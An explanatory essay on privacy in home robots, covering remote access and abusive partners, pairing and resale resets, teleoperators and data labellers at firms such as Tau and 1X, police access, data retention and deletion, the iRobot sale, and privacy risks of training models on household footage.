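If a woman ends her husband's remote access to a home robot, a message telling him so could put her in danger. The app could instead show him the same "robot offline" notice that appears when the battery is flat or the Wi-Fi fails. But a daughter whose mother lives alone needs to know whether her mother has turned off remote viewing or the fall detector has failed. One answer is to separate the video from the fall alerts, so that ending remote viewing leaves the alerts and their test signals running, and to give no reason for the missing picture. The husband may still guess what happened. A log that shows the wife when he watched may also show him when she changed a setting, so entries about a resident's own privacy settings should be visible only to that resident.

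Support staff at a robot's maker will sometimes hear from a caller who says that an abusive partner controls the account. If staff transfer the account to the caller, an abuser could tell the same story to gain access. Staff can safely explain how to remove everyone's access at the robot itself, because doing so doesn't let the caller see old recordings or watch anyone. Makers should therefore make access easier to remove than to gain. These measures don't help against an abuser who reads the victim's phone over their shoulder or forbids them to touch the robot. In that case, the best protection may be to unplug the robot or leave it behind.

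### Pairing, resale and reset

Pairing first registers someone as a robot's user, and all access granted later depends on it. Physical access to the robot is better evidence that someone is entitled to use it than being within Bluetooth range, because the signal passes through walls and can reach the pavement outside. In a good design, the owner holds down a button on the robot, which shows a one-time code on its screen for two minutes, and the owner scans the code or types it into the app. The robot accepts no other set-up message before that, and it notifies existing users that a new phone has been added.

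Even a short code is enough if the robot limits guesses. A six-digit code has a million possible values. An intruder who could try ten a second for two minutes would make 1,200 guesses and have about a 1 in 830 chance of finding the code. A limit of five attempts reduces that chance to 1 in 200,000, and the intruder would also have to be there while the owner was holding the button.

Anyone who can reach the robot, including a carer, a guest or a thief, can press its pairing button. Adding a second phone should therefore need approval from a current user. An owner who has lost the only paired phone can reset the robot, which erases all the old data, and pair it as new. A thief could also reset a stolen robot vacuum cleaner and use it, but would not get the map of the owner's home.

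People who sell a robot may still have access to it without knowing. If the couple sell theirs to a neighbour, erasing its memory removes the maps and keys, but the maker's cloud may still list its serial number under their account. In that case, the old access grants would still work when the neighbour connects the robot to her Wi-Fi, and the couple could see into her living room. A proper reset has to remove the grants on the server as well as the data on the robot, and cancel any tokens on the old phones. It should also work without the sellers, who may have lost the password or died. The server can end all earlier grants whenever someone makes a new pairing at the robot, so the buyer is protected even if the seller forgets a step.

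The neighbour also has to trust that the reset worked. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an intruder could implant software in a Unitree robot's start-up routine that steals data and blocks new firmware without the user's knowledge. If that software controls the reset, the robot might display "all data erased" and change nothing. The permanent program in the chip that checks signatures at start-up should therefore carry out the reset and install a signed copy of the maker's software.

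Some makers will want a theft lock that ties the robot to its first account until the owner releases it. This deters thieves, but it also lets an abusive account holder keep control of the robot permanently and makes robots from house clearances unusable. A lock could instead stop the robot from moving until the maker has checked the sale, while a reset still ends all existing access to its cameras and data. A care provider that moves 200 robots between residents also needs a reset that doesn't depend on the previous account, so that staff can do it in the room without needing a password from the former resident's family.

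## Remote operators, data labellers and police

A robot that is secure against intruders can still show the inside of someone's home to strangers. Its maker pays remote operators to steer it when its software gets stuck, and data labellers to mark up recorded images for training later software. Police officers with a court order can demand any data the maker has kept. The server's access checks let all of these people through because they have permission.

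### Why a person still drives

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely and sees through its sensors. Home humanoids depend on it because homes vary so much. A factory robot finds the same part in the same place under the same light, while in a flat the cat may be asleep on the keyboard and somebody may have moved the cups. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, gives these examples and argues that simulators reproduce such variety poorly. A teleoperated session gets the chore done and gives the software an example to learn from.

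Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has sent humanoid cleaners to people's homes since late July 2026. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, says today's AI can't fully control a humanoid by itself, and he expects much more independent robots around 2028 or 2029 (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). A rival, Gatsby, said it completed a fully autonomous clean in the same city in May 2026, at $150 a visit (The Gadgeteer, 2026, *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage*). If so, much more independent robots may come sooner than Koch expects, though Tau's assisted cleans cost only $30 an hour.

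Robots differ in what their operators can see and hear. Tau's have cameras on the head and wrists, and the wrist cameras give a close view of whatever the hands are near, such as a prescription on the kitchen counter. The operator can speak to people in the home through a loudspeaker, but the microphones stay off, so the operator can't hear their answers or a telephone call in the next room.

Tau's operator decides when the robot works alone and when to take over. A person may therefore be watching while the software controls the robot, so a customer who asks only whether a human is in control could get a misleading answer. Cutting the video feed whenever the software is in control would be more private, but then nobody would see that the robot was about to knock something over.

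### What 1X promises for Neo

1X sells a humanoid robot called Neo for $20,000, or $499 a month. It planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The NESS (2025) quotes 1X's website, which describes Neo as autonomous by default and invites owners to book a "1X Expert" for any chore it doesn't know. Early on, Neo didn't know how to do most chores. When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with the robot, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every chore it did, which included loading forks into a dishwasher, wiping a table and folding her sweater.

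The owner picks a chore and a time in the app, and the operator connects at that time. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do much of the early work, and the first buyers have to accept that an employee will see them and their home.

The company's stated safeguards are that an operator connects only with the owner's approval, that the system can blur people, that owners can bar rooms, and that a ring of light on the robot's head glows during a session. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing. An outsider can check only part of this:

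| Safeguard | What an owner can check at home | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and a booked time | Booked sessions start when they should | Whether anyone can connect without approval |
| Blurred people | Nothing, unless 1X shows the operator's view | Whether 1X also keeps a sharp copy |
| Barred rooms | The robot stays out | Whether an operator can override the ban or look in through the door |
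| Light ring | It glows during booked sessions | Whether it can stay dark during others |
| Opt-out | Nothing | What 1X still collects |

A technically minded owner can learn a little more from the router's log. Even if the traffic is encrypted, a long, heavy upload at three in the morning would be a reason to ask questions. It wouldn't prove that anyone was watching, because the robot might be sending a backup or a fault report.

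The default settings are also unclear, because The Jerusalem Post reports that the system *can* blur figures, not that it does so unless the owner objects. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which Neo works better the more data its owner gives up, which gives owners a reason to loosen each setting. He has also acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

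The documents a customer accepted when reserving a Neo contain none of these promises. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, lists contact details, payments, cookies and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its operators or video from the home. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), dated a day later, don't mention recording or teleoperation either. They refer buyers to separate terms of sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase. The deposit remains refundable for 14 days after an invitation to buy, so that is a good time for anyone concerned about operators to ask for the terms of sale. A chief executive's statements in interviews protect customers less than a contract does, because the company can change its practice without breaking a written promise.

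### Tau's compulsory recording

Tau's customers can't switch off recording during a clean, according to the company policy quoted by Song (2026) in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Tau stores the video, depth data, telemetry and every movement command the operator sends. It describes recording as "why the service is priced the way it is". Micro1, which supplies such data, estimates that the industry spends more than $100 million a year on real-world recordings, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

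The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless customers opt in, and they can bar it from any other room, corner or object. An adult must be at home throughout. Anyone present can stop the visit, including a guest who never agreed to it, though the customer may lose the $30. In an emergency the operator can make the robot lie down and disable its movement.

More people can see Tau's recorded video than its live video, which goes only to an operator station on the company's premises. Antipov (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, reports that Tau stores the recordings in Google's cloud, encrypted in transit and at rest. Staff can open them for training, safety and quality checks, including from outside the premises, and a labelling contractor has view-only access. Tau doesn't blur faces, though it says it does no facial recognition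 and doesn't sell the data.

In late July Koch described a team of three engineers doing a few cleans a week. In so small a firm, the same person may well drive the robot and search its recordings, and separating those jobs would be hard. By December Tau had expanded to Los Angeles and usually sent two robots to each clean, and it is aiming for 1,000 cleans a week in 2027. If each clean lasted an hour and each robot had three cameras, they would record 6,000 hours of video a week. Three engineers couldn't watch that much, so contractors would probably see more of it.

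### How much an operator needs to see

Remote operators may not need a sharp picture. Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, tested this with a two-armed research robot. Privacy concerns had contributed to the closure of Heaphy, an earlier project in which online gig workers drove robots. The researchers reasoned that software could not simply find and hide sensitive objects, because people drive robots where software fails to recognise things, so their filters altered the whole picture.

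In a survey of 47 people, the favourite filter grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches, gave each patch its average colour, and then shifted all the colours so that familiar packaging looked strange. One respondent liked that such patches showed there was a credit card "but nothing else". Of those surveyed, 59% said they would in some cases show operators clearer pictures in return for better work, for instance if certain objects stayed hidden.

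Eighteen volunteers then drove the robot, which stood behind a barrier in the same room. Each had four minutes to put three objects from a table into a box, once with each of three views. The clean view showed everything. The obscured view used the colour-shifted patches, dropped colour from the 3D image, and blacked out anything too close to the camera. The box view showed only plain boxes where the objects were. After each attempt the volunteers answered a quiz about what they had seen, such as whether there was medication or political literature on the table. Then they drove the robot again, this time only to find out as much as they could.

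The number of objects that reached the box did not differ significantly between the clean and obscured views. Volunteers rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use but 2.06 points better for privacy. In the snooping round, people pushed objects around to read the labels, held them up to the camera and squeezed them to find out whether they were cloth. This doubled their quiz scores with the clean view but made no significant difference with the other two views.

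A test with eighteen people is too small to show that the obscured view doesn't worsen performance, only that any drop was too small to stand out. Packing a box is also easy to do with a coarse picture. An operator wiping a counter has to see crumbs, which coarse patches would hide. Volunteers improved a great deal with practice on the box view, though, so a professional who drives a robot all day might manage with much less detail than a beginner.

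Vision software now recognises far more than it did in 2015. Masking systems, for example, can hide selected objects in live video. A modern filter could keep the area around the robot's hands sharp and show the rest of the room in less detail. The snooping round would be worth repeating with such a filter, because an operator could read a letter by putting the robot's hand next to it.

### Pictures from test Roombas

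Data labellers look at pictures from a robot, outline each object and type its name, such as "chair" or "cable". Robot makers often send this work to platforms that pay people in other countries by the task, so a picture of a hallway may appear on a home computer on another continent.

In 2020, test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed homes from floor level. iRobot, which makes Roombas, sent the pictures to the labelling company Scale AI, and gig workers in Venezuela then posted some of them in online groups where they discussed their work. Eileen Guo reported this in MIT Technology Review in December 2022. The magazine had obtained 15 screenshots, including one of a young woman sitting on the toilet and another of a child lying on the floor.

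iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures. It said that they came from development machines with special hardware and software that it had never sold to consumers. The people who had these machines were paid data collectors and employees, who had signed agreements accepting that the robots would send video back for training. Each machine carried a bright green sticker that read "video recording in progress". iRobot also said that it was up to the collectors to remove anything they considered sensitive, including children, from the rooms where the robot worked. It announced that it was ending its relationship with the provider that had leaked the pictures. Scale AI, for its part, said that workers who shared the images had broken their own agreements.

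Nearly a dozen testers then contacted Guo to say they felt misled. They had agreed to recording but had not understood that people, rather than software, would look at the pictures. An agreement to share video with "service providers" technically covers labellers, but few people reading that phrase would expect a stranger to see them on the toilet.

The testers' agreements failed when workers who were entitled to see the pictures copied them, without anyone breaking into a server. iRobot had little power to prevent this because the workers had no contract with it. A view-only rule like Tau's makes downloading harder, but it doesn't stop a worker from photographing the screen with a phone. Blurring people before the pictures left iRobot would have protected the testers better, as a floor-cleaning robot has to recognise a leg as an obstacle but doesn't need to know whose it is.

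### What police and courts can get

In the United States, prosecutors and lawyers in civil cases can usually issue a subpoena, a demand for evidence, without a judge's approval. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Under federal law, police can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as names and connection times, from companies that store people's messages and files, but they normally need a warrant for the contents. It is less clear how far those rules apply to robot makers. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, a lawyer warns that both subpoenas and warrants could be used to obtain data from a home robot.

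A home robot's video can be sought as evidence even when the person it assists is not suspected of a crime. If an older woman falls while her carer is in the next room, and the family sues the carer's agency, both sides will want the video. It will also show months of the carer's work and the grandchild's visits.

Companies sometimes give recordings to police without an order. In July 2022 Amazon told a US senator that Ring, its doorbell-camera business, had given footage to police 11 times that year without the owners' consent, in what it judged to be emergencies. 1X's privacy policy allows disclosure to authorities when the company believes in good faith that it is necessary *or appropriate* to comply with the law, "lawful requests" and legal process. That wording is broader than a promise to require a warrant, though the policy was written for a website.

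A company can give police only the data it holds. If video stays on the robot, police have to come to the house with a warrant, and the woman will normally know about it and can call a lawyer. She might never learn of a search at the maker's offices if a court has ordered the company not to tell her. Knightscope, which makes security robots, keeps raw video on the machine for at most 30 days, so an officer who arrives more than 30 days after an incident will find no video of it unless somebody has made a copy. With end-to-end encryption, the maker can still store the video, but police would get scrambled files and a record of when the robot connected. They could then try to get the video through the daughter's phone, which holds a key.

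Teleoperation weakens both protections. The operator has to see the video, so during a session the maker is one end of the encrypted connection. A maker could use a new key for each approved session and store nothing afterwards, so that a later court order would yield no video. Tau keeps its recordings without a fixed time limit, so a court could order it to hand over video of any past cleaning session it has not deleted.

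A court might also order a maker to start recording. In the early 2000s the FBI obtained orders to listen to conversations in a car through its emergency-call system. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2003, mainly because the listening stopped the emergency service from working. That reasoning would protect a household less well if its robot could clean and listen at the same time. If the robot is built to block any session that nobody in the room has approved, the maker can tell the court it has no way to listen. Investigators could still demand new software, as the FBI did in 2016 when it asked Apple to help unlock an iPhone.

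### "A remote operator is no different from a human cleaner"

People have long let strangers into their homes to clean. A cleaner can open drawers, read letters, overhear arguments and copy a key, and most households accept this. Tau's operator can't hear anything or pocket a ring, so in these respects the operator is arguably less intrusive than a cleaner.

A household usually knows its cleaner's name and face, and can ask her neighbours or previous clients about her. With a remotely operated robot, it sees the machine but not the operator. Butler and colleagues suggest that distance and anonymity may make operators more of a concern than workers in the home. A cleaner who meets her client every week may hesitate to laugh about the client's bathroom. A robot maker could reduce the distance and anonymity by showing the operator's name and photograph in the app and letting households ask for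 the same person each time, although that would expose operators to customers who harass them.

Recording is a bigger difference between a cleaner and a remote operator. A cleaner who notices the incontinence tablets may remember them and gossip, but she can't replay what she saw or give a colleague an exact copy. Remote control doesn't require recording, since a company could show the operator live video and save nothing. The comparison would be fairly good for a teleoperated service that kept no recordings, but it is poor for one that records every visit.

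Recording lets more people see inside the home. A household that hires a cleaner lets one person see its kitchen, but with Tau the kitchen could be seen by the operator, any employee with a training, safety or quality task, and the labelling contractor's workers. The household can't know how many people that is.

A household's options after a theft or leak also depend on how far away the person responsible is. If a cleaner steals or spreads pictures, the victim knows who she is and can report her to the local police or sue her. Tau's operators work in San Francisco, so its customers there have much the same options. A family whose pictures leaked from a labeller's home in Venezuela would in practice have to pursue the company, and the outcome would depend on the company's terms. 1X's pre-order terms cap its total liability at the deposit. Those terms cover only the reservation, but a buyer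 should check the terms of sale for a similar clause.

### Controls on the people who look

Role-based access gives each job only the data it needs. For a robot maker, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Job | What the person sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Live view from one robot, sharp only around the hands | During a session that someone in the home approved |
| Support | Battery level, error codes, software version | While a customer's request is open |
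| Labeller | Single cropped pictures with people blurred and no address | One batch at a time |
| Engineer | The minute before a fault | After a colleague has agreed |

Broad job titles can undo these limits. For its warehouse robot, Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice* restricts customers' data to support staff and "certain individuals" who work on improving the product. In a company where most staff work on the product, that could be nearly everyone. The engineer's row requires a second person to approve requests because people who can approve their own have no real limit on their access. In a team of three, the second person might have to be an outsider.

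Remote sessions should be short and end automatically. If an owner gives standing permission for working hours, an operator could look in at any time during 40 hours a week. Three booked 20-minute sessions a week would reduce that to one hour. Someone in the home should press a button on the robot to start each session, because a daughter could approve one in the app from her office while her mother is in the bath. The server should cut the video when the time is up, even if the chore isn't finished, and ten more minutes should require another press.

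Keeping local copies off operators' and labellers' computers would have made the Roomba leak harder. The software can stream pictures without saving them and block screenshots, and a company can require people to work in a room where phones aren't allowed. That rule is hard to enforce for labellers who work from home, but the software can print a faint code across each picture that identifies the viewer and the time. The code doesn't prevent someone from photographing the screen, but the company can use it to identify who took the photograph, which gives workers who know about it a good reason not to try.

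Logs of who viewed a robot's camera footage are useful only if someone reads them, and the household has the most reason to. The app could tell a resident that an operator watched for 18 minutes on Tuesday and that two labellers later saw nine pictures from that session. To do this, the maker must keep a record linking each picture to its home, even if the labellers never see it. That record is sensitive, but without it the maker couldn't warn the right family after a leak. A tamper-evident log would also reveal if an employee had erased an entry.

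An independent auditor can test privacy protections that a household cannot verify, even with the log. The auditor could ask an employee to try to connect to a test robot without approval, check whether the operator's screen shows the blurring the maker advertises, and count the people whose accounts can open stored video. The auditor could also add a few marked pictures of an invented home to the labelling queue and later search for them online to check for leaks. The results would need to be public, because the maker pays the auditor and would rather publish favourable findings than unfavourable ones.

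Governments could make such an audit a condition of operating. KQED reports that a proposed county permit scheme in the San Francisco Bay Area would track the rollout of commercial humanoids. Its sponsor, a county official named Mueller, wants the data to judge risks such as job losses and fires. The county could easily add a question to the permit form about who can watch the robots' video, and from where.

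## Storage, deletion and use for training

A court, a data labeller or a thief can get a recording from a robot's maker only while the maker still has it. Retention is how long an organisation keeps data. Deletion means destroying data so that nobody, including the organisation, can recover them. Purpose limitation, the rule that limits how data can be used based on why they were collected, applies for as long as the data exist.

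A maker can respect one of these ideas and ignore another. If it deletes the older woman's floor plan after a week but sells a copy to a furniture shop on the second day, it violates purpose limitation despite the short retention period. If it keeps the video of her fall for three years because her family is suing the carer's agency, the period is long, but the purpose may be proper.

People also mistake uninstalling the app or anonymising a floor plan for deletion. Uninstalling the app removes data from the phone, but Roomba maps stay in the cloud, as iRobot's *Imprint® Smart Maps* explains. An anonymised floor plan still describes one particular home.

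### A month of video and a month of events

A camera that records compressed video at 2 megabits a second produces 21.6 gigabytes a day, or about 650 gigabytes in 30 days. An event record such as "fall detected, bedroom, 03:12" takes perhaps 200 bytes. Twenty such records a day add up to 120 kilobytes in 30 days, about five million times less than the video.

Beko estimates that its robot vacuum cleaners produce 50 to 100 kilobytes an hour, or 1 to 5 megabytes with live maps. Robot lawnmowers produce far more. Navimow's *EU Data Act Notification* (2026) estimates 4 to 8 gigabytes a day, including camera images, with 90% stored locally and 10% on a server. If that split applies to every kind of data, a mower producing 8 gigabytes a day sends 24 gigabytes a month to a server.

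The amount of data stored is a poor guide to what it reveals. The photograph row below assumes 20 pictures a day of 200 kilobytes each.

| Store | Size after 30 days | What an intruder could learn | What a company's buyer would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 650 GB | Faces, bodies, letters, visitors, valuables | Training material, and footage of everyone in the house |
| Obstacle photographs | 120 MB | What was on the floor, and sometimes who was standing there | Examples of household clutter |
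| Map with timed positions | A few MB | The layout, and the hours when the house is empty | Size of the home, furniture, clues to income and health |
| Event records | 120 KB | Falls and nights out of bed | A health history, if it comes with a name |

Babiloni (2026) points out in *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar* that makers could use maps and cleaning routines to build advertising profiles. She also describes a man in Taiwan who used his robot vacuum cleaner to record his wife's affair in 2023. He won his lawsuit with the recordings but received a five-month prison sentence for invading her privacy.

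Makers have a financial reason to delete video. At a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 650 gigabytes costs $13 a month for each robot. The event records cost almost nothing to store, so a maker that never thinks about deletion will probably keep them for years, even though they amount to a medical record.

### What makers say they keep

Makers describe their practices in privacy policies and in the notices that the EU's Data Act requires for connected products. Five makers of robot vacuum cleaners give enough detail to compare. They are iRobot (2024), Roborock (*Trust Center*, 2026), Anker (*EU Data Act Notice*, for its eufy brand), Xiaomi (*Robot Vacuums*) and SharkNinja (*Connected Devices*). iRobot last updated its policy on 6 November 2024, before the company changed hands.

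| Maker | Home maps | Camera pictures | Retention | Training and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRobot | Sent to iRobot unless the owner opts out | Obstacle pictures sent only if the owner opts in | As long as needed, with no fixed limit | Research and product improvement; may keep anonymised data |
| Roborock | Among the data collected | Obstacle pictures encrypted on the robot | No period given | AI trained on simulated homes and laboratory data |
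| Anker | On the robot and in the cloud | None listed | Until the owner closes the account or Anker stops maintaining the device | Product improvement |
| Xiaomi | None listed | None listed | Usually 90 to 550 days | None listed |
| SharkNinja | Sent to the app | Stay on the robot | Up to 6 years after a purchase | Usage statistics improve products |

Xiaomi's range is the easiest to hold a company to, because an owner can ask after 550 days whether the data have been deleted. A promise to keep data only "as long as needed" is hard to breach when one of the needs is improving the product, because that need never ends. For robot mowers, Navimow sets a retention period of one month for camera images, and Roborock's *EU Data Act Notification* (2026) sets three months for navigation data.

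Navimow also tells users that they have no right to erase non-personal data. Its list of product data includes both blade speed and camera images. A picture of a neighbour's children is personal data, so Navimow's separate privacy policy should apply to it, but someone first has to notice that the picture shows them.

Roborock makes the strongest promises about sound and video. It says that its vacuum cleaners process voice commands on board, and that neither the robot nor the cloud keeps audio or video from calls. It is less clear about maps. Roborock's *5 essential privacy tips for smart home devices* states that maps never go to the cloud, while the January 2026 page lists map data among the things the company collects. The tips page also says that photographs are decrypted and then sent through Roborock's server, which suggests that the server could read them even if it stores nothing.

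Some makers of robot vacuums told the Australian consumer group CHOICE that their robots delete a picture once they have identified the object in it (*What your robot vacuum knows about you*). Others said the picture goes to a cloud server if the user asks to see it in the app, so viewing a picture can create a copy of it. Dreame (2024) said that its robots neither stored nor uploaded obstacle photographs.

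SharkNinja promises that pictures stay on the robot, but this does not cover intruders, such as one using the certificate flaw of 2026. DJI's Local Data Mode prevents this kind of intrusion by keeping the robot offline. Wilmot reports that navigation and obstacle avoidance still work in this mode, but that only the Romo 2 has it so far.

Schneier (2024), in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, summarises an Ecovacs policy that let the company collect maps, voice recordings, photographs and videos for research. The company could also keep and use recordings that users had deleted in the app.

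### Deleting every copy

Even an honest maker finds it hard to delete data, because copies end up in backups, in test folders and with contractors. Roborock says in the privacy notice for its mowers that it may not be able to remove data from its backups immediately, and that it isolates the data until the backups expire.

Encryption offers a way round this. The robot can encrypt each day's recordings with a different key and keep the keys outside the backup system. To delete the recordings from 4 March, it destroys that day's 32-byte key, which makes every copy of them unreadable, including those on tapes in a warehouse. A robot with a 30-day storage limit would destroy its oldest key every midnight.

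The method fails for any copy that somebody has already decrypted. A labeller has to see a picture to label it, so training sets usually contain readable copies. The maker therefore needs to record which pictures went into each training set so that it can find the woman's when she asks.

### How the Roomba's maps changed owners

Robot owners have no say in who later buys the company they bought from. On 14 December 2025, iRobot (2025) announced that Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese manufacturer that made most of its robots and had lent it money, would acquire it through bankruptcy. By then iRobot had sold more than 50 million devices (Demaitre, 2026, *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*), and its value had fallen from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million (Fortune, 2025, *Roomba parent company iRobot files for bankruptcy*).

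Two members of Congress asked the Treasury on 8 January to review the deal, arguing that it could help a foreign power spy on Americans. On 20 January the government told the bankruptcy court that the sale could be subject to a national security review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026). Three days later iRobot (2026) announced that Picea owned all of its shares, without mentioning a review.

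Because Picea bought iRobot as a company, iRobot still held the maps and could keep its old promise never to sell customers' personal information. Its 2024 policy had warned that it might share personal information in connection with a sale of shares. Another clause allowed access by companies "owned by the same company as iRobot", which now includes any other business that Picea owns.

iRobot set up a barrier against this. A new American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, is responsible for protecting US customers' data. Its board consists of independent US citizens, and it has its own data security officer. iRobot says that the arrangement separates its foreign owner from data about customers in the US and elsewhere, although it describes the subsidiary's own responsibility as covering US data. In November 2026 it told Babiloni that it would never sell or misuse customers' data.

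There is no public evidence that Picea has obtained or misused home maps. Nobody has published an audit of the barrier, and customers can't check it themselves. Whether it works depends on details iRobot has not announced, such as whether Picea's engineers can log in to repair the cloud service and who can dismiss the board.

The Federal Trade Commission may hold a buyer to the seller's privacy promises. *From Roombas to Regulators* (Overberg, 2026) cites the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, when the commission's chairman wrote that any purchaser should be bound by the existing privacy policy. iRobot's existing policy already allowed the company to do a good deal with customers' data.

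Owners who had turned off map uploads had the best protection, because iRobot had no map of their homes to hand over. A maker could give everyone nearly the same protection by encrypting maps with a key on the owner's phone. It could also offer to delete all stored maps before a sale closes. That offer has to come early because owners could later lose the app, which is one of the places where they request deletion. Fortune notes that if Picea ever wound iRobot down, Roombas would still clean but might lose their app and cloud connection.

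### Why a model outlasts the recording

Suppose the woman's robot photographed her on the bathroom floor in March. In April the maker used the picture to train its next fall detector, which is a different purpose from checking whether she needed help. In June the maker deleted the picture at her request.

Deleting a picture does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Weights are the millions of numbers that determine the model's output. During training, the model makes a prediction about the picture, and software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later adjustments build on the ones from that picture, so nobody can simply subtract them.

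Retraining the model without her picture removes its influence, but for a large model this can take weeks and cost a lot. To reduce the work, a maker could divide 10,000 homes into 20 groups in advance, train a separate model on each group's pictures and combine the 20 models' predictions by vote. When one home asks for deletion, only its group's model needs retraining. However, each model learns from fewer pictures, so the combined prediction may be less accurate than that of a single model trained on all of them.

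The privacy risk of training a model on people's pictures depends on what an outsider can learn from the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a picture and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about pictures they were trained on, so the attacker trains some models with the picture and some without, records how confident each one is about it, and checks which group the robot maker's model resembles.

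The attacker learns only whether the woman's photograph was used in training, but if all the training pictures came from people who had fallen at home, a yes reveals that she fell. A burglar won't have the photograph needed for the test, but an insurer might have it in a claim file.

Other attacks recover the training data itself. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried to make the image generator Stable Diffusion reproduce 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in its training data (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*). They recovered about a hundred near-copies, a low rate even though they had chosen the images most likely to be reproduced. Repetition is still a concern for robots, because a household robot photographs the same bedroom thousands of times.

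A model that controls a robot arm outputs movements, so it is hard to recover training images from it. Some developers also train world models, which predict what the robot's camera will see next. Because these models generate images, makers should assume they can leak training images much as image generators can.

### Training without collecting the recordings

Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's recordings in one place. For the fall detector it would work like this:

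1. The maker's server sends the current model to a few hundred robots.
2. Each robot trains its copy overnight on recordings from its own home.
3. Each robot sends back the changes to its copy's weights, called an update, and no pictures.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.
5. The server sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

The updates are calculated from the woman's pictures and can reveal them, even though no labeller in another country sees her bathroom. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of three pixels by three weights and add a fourth number, the bias. The correction for each weight is its pixel's brightness times an error signal, and the correction for the bias is the error signal alone.

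| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in her picture | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Correction, with an error signal of 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Correction divided by 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |

The server receives only the middle row, but dividing that row by its last number recovers the picture exactly. For larger models, an attacker needs a longer method called gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the update it would produce, and keeps changing the noise until its update matches the real one. The result often looks like the original picture.

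In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2024), Li, Ding and Zhao tested this on robots that learn by trial and error. Their simulated robot moved around a room to get a better view of an object. Using only the updates, the researchers reconstructed what the robot had seen, the action it had taken and the reward signal that measured how well it had done. They did this in 120 room layouts and for two families of learning methods.

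The rooms came from a simulator, AI2-THOR, and are tidier than real ones. Pictures also become harder to recover when an update combines many of them. In the example above, an update from two pictures would give back only a mixture. The experiment shows that a maker can't call updates harmless just because they contain no pictures, but not how much an attacker would recover from a night's training in a real bedroom.

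Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Suppose the woman's robot has the update 3 and a neighbour's has 5. The robots agree on a secret random number, 17. Hers adds it and sends 20, and the neighbour's subtracts it and sends −12. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct total, without learning either update. With hundreds of robots, each robot shares a different secret number with each of many others.

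A dishonest maker could still invent all the other robots in a round, subtract their updates and be left with the woman's update. Hiding updates also makes it harder to spot a hacked robot that sends harmful updates, and the finished model can still memorise a picture. A robot also has to store recordings in order to train on them, so a device that could have overwritten every frame instead holds several days of video, which a thief could steal or the police could seize with a warrant.

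Federated learning appears workable for robot models. *FedVLA* (2025) applied it to a model that turns camera images and instructions in everyday language into arm movements, and reported success rates comparable to those from training on pooled data. This result covers only how well the robot works, so a maker would still need to test what personal data the model updates leak.

### Differential privacy, per frame or per home

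Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person's data. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can reveal about whether that unit was in the data. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions. Training meets the condition by limiting how much each unit can change the model and then adding random noise.

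The maker chooses the unit that differential privacy protects. If that unit is a single frame, a guarantee of ε = 0.01 hides whether any one frame was in the data. If a home supplies 1,000 frames, the guarantee for the whole home weakens to ε = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The last column below shows how sure an outsider who started at 50% could become that the home took part, assuming δ = 0.

| Frames from one home | ε for the home | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
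|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.25% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At one frame a second, the robot takes 1,000 frames in under 17 minutes. The privacy limits for that many frames are worst cases, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but the maker can no longer promise that it is. δ, which allows for exceptions to the limit, grows even faster than ε. If δ is one in 100,000 per frame, the standard formula gives a δ above 1 for 1,000 frames, which guarantees nothing. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertised "ε = 0.01" unless the maker also names the unit it applies to, such as a single frame.

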